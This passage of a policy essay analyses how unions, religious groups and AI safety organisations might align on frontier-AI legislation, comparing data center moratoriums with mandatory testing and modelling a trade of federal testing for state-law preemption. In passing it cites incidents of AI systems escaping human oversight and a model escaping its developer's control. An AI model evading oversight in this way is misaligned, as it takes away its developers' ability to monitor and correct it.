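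That bill would also have suspended state cap-and-trade programs for several years. Because it failed, California and a group of northeastern states kept theirs, which still operate. If Congress had passed a weak version, environmentalists might have lost the state programs and gained little in return.

AI policy hasn't divided the parties this much yet. The risk that it will depends partly on which members of the coalition are most visible. The AFL-CIO mostly supports Democrats, so a safety bill that its president announced would look Democratic, whatever it contained. The Institute for Family Studies or a Southern Baptist leader could announce the same bill without making it look Democratic.

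### A moratorium isn't a safety test

Popular anger and safety policy are easiest to confuse in the case of data center moratoriums. Having fewer computers would slow AI development somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grows fourfold a year and a moratorium leaves American labs with 20% less computing than they would have had, they would reach any given size of training run about two months later. Halving their computing would delay them by six months.

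The actual delay could be shorter, because a lab could keep training at full speed by using computers that would otherwise serve its customers. It could also rent computers abroad. Sanders's bill would restrict exports of AI hardware, but state and local bans can't.

Amodei's proposed wait is also about two months, but it would come when evaluators had a new model to examine. A shortage of computers would delay the model without giving anyone the right to examine it. The July FRONTIER Act also reaches further than a building ban, since it covers any company that does business in the United States and trains a large enough model, wherever the computers are. So safety groups have good reason to support testing rules over moratoriums, unless they think almost any delay is worth having.

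Some people think delaying AI would reduce catastrophic risk. An extra six months might matter a lot if researchers are making steady progress on controlling AI. The case for delay is weaker if it mostly lets less careful developers catch up, or if it makes the public less willing to accept stricter rules.

### Should safety groups join a populist movement?

FLI has gone furthest in building a broad alliance, through its meeting in New Orleans and its liaison to churches. PauseAI, a protest group that started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general models until developers can make them safe. It lists job losses and inequality among the dangers of AI, so someone who joins over those worries may end up supporting a pause.

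ControlAI, a British group, has worked more through legislators. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the British Parliament, from several parties, had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In its statement, the group praises specialized AI for science and medicine but warns about superintelligence. The evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump in 2025 made the same distinction, so ControlAI's approach has a better chance with Republicans than one that opposes the whole industry.

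Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warned against popular movements in a 2025 essay, *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement*. He argued that safety groups couldn't steer a mass movement once it existed, and that the movement would make safety policy easier to dismiss as partisan or astroturf. He isn't against legislation, and said the July FRONTIER Act was "actually worth going for," as quoted in *What They're Saying*.

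The 2026 midterms support part of his argument, because few voters who opposed a local data center were thinking about losing control of AI. But safety groups didn't create the movement against data centers and couldn't have prevented it, so they can choose only whether to work with it.

Safety bills have also become stronger since the movement grew, and the latest ones no longer override stronger state laws. Popular anger may have contributed, but lawmakers may instead have been responding to the summer's incidents of AI systems escaping human oversight and to several whistleblower accounts, all of which ARI cited in its September letter. Trahan and Obernolte had already narrowed their preemption clause in July, more than three months before the election.

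Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose a different goal in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organizations take time to change. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that hospitals, courts and employers can cope when AI fails or someone misuses it.

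Unions should like this approach better than a ban on superintelligence. A worker's right to a hearing before she loses her job to software is a reform of this kind, and would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived. But resilient hospitals and courts can't do much about a model that has escaped its developer's control, which is why the federal bills include a power to halt one. Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, so they needn't object to that power. The choice between the two approaches is mainly about what the coalition asks for first.

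### Testing in return for preemption

Suppose Congress offers a bill that requires independent testing of every new frontier model and lets the Commerce Secretary block dangerous ones. In return, federal law overrides some state laws. Each group's likely response depends on which ones:

| State laws the bill overrides | Unions | Churches and family groups | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI laws except those protecting children | Oppose it, because they would lose California's firing law | Divided, since chatbot laws survive but rules on human decisions don't | Mostly oppose it |
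| Only laws on frontier developers | Little at stake | Little at stake | Divided |
| None that are stronger | Could support it | Could support it | Support it |

The first version would probably fail, because it gives unions strong reason to oppose it and Democrats will control the House. The second, which resembles the July FRONTIER Act, is harder for safety groups to judge. The Institute for Law & AI wanted Congress to reject the June draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

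Safety groups have to estimate the value of the state and federal laws and how well the federal law would be enforced. For example, a group might value the existing state laws at 1 and a well-enforced federal law at 3, and see a 50% chance that the Commerce Department will enforce the federal law well.

- If it accepts the trade, the state laws are gone. The result is 3 if the department enforces the law and 0 if it doesn't, or 1.5 on average.
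- If it refuses and Congress does nothing else, it keeps the state laws, worth 1.
- If it refuses and Congress later passes a bill that spares state laws, the result is 3 with good enforcement and 1 without, or 2 on average.

With these numbers, the group should refuse only if it thinks the better bill has more than an even chance of passing later. If it thinks good enforcement has only a one-in-four chance, accepting is worth 0.75, and it should refuse regardless of what happens later. The values are invented, but enforcement matters a lot, and Trump will choose the Commerce Secretary until January 2029.

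The trade would be much safer if the bill kept state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, a small change suggested by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing. Without this change, a delay like the SAFE AI Act's could leave 18 months with neither state nor federal rules. It wouldn't help if the department later stopped enforcing the law, so safety groups would also want state attorneys general to be able to enforce it, as the July bill allows.

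Unions and churches could let the second version pass without losing anything they care about, but some evidence suggests that unions would resist. Labor groups opposed the June draft even though its freeze was limited to AI development. They may have feared that courts would interpret "development" to include hiring software, which is less likely under the July bill's narrower wording. Unions would have more reason to help safety groups that had first insisted on whistleblower protection or testified for a state bill on automated firing. The Catholic bishops would probably be easier to persuade, since they have asked for guardrails on both the development and the use of AI, and a bill that covered only development would give them half of what they asked for.
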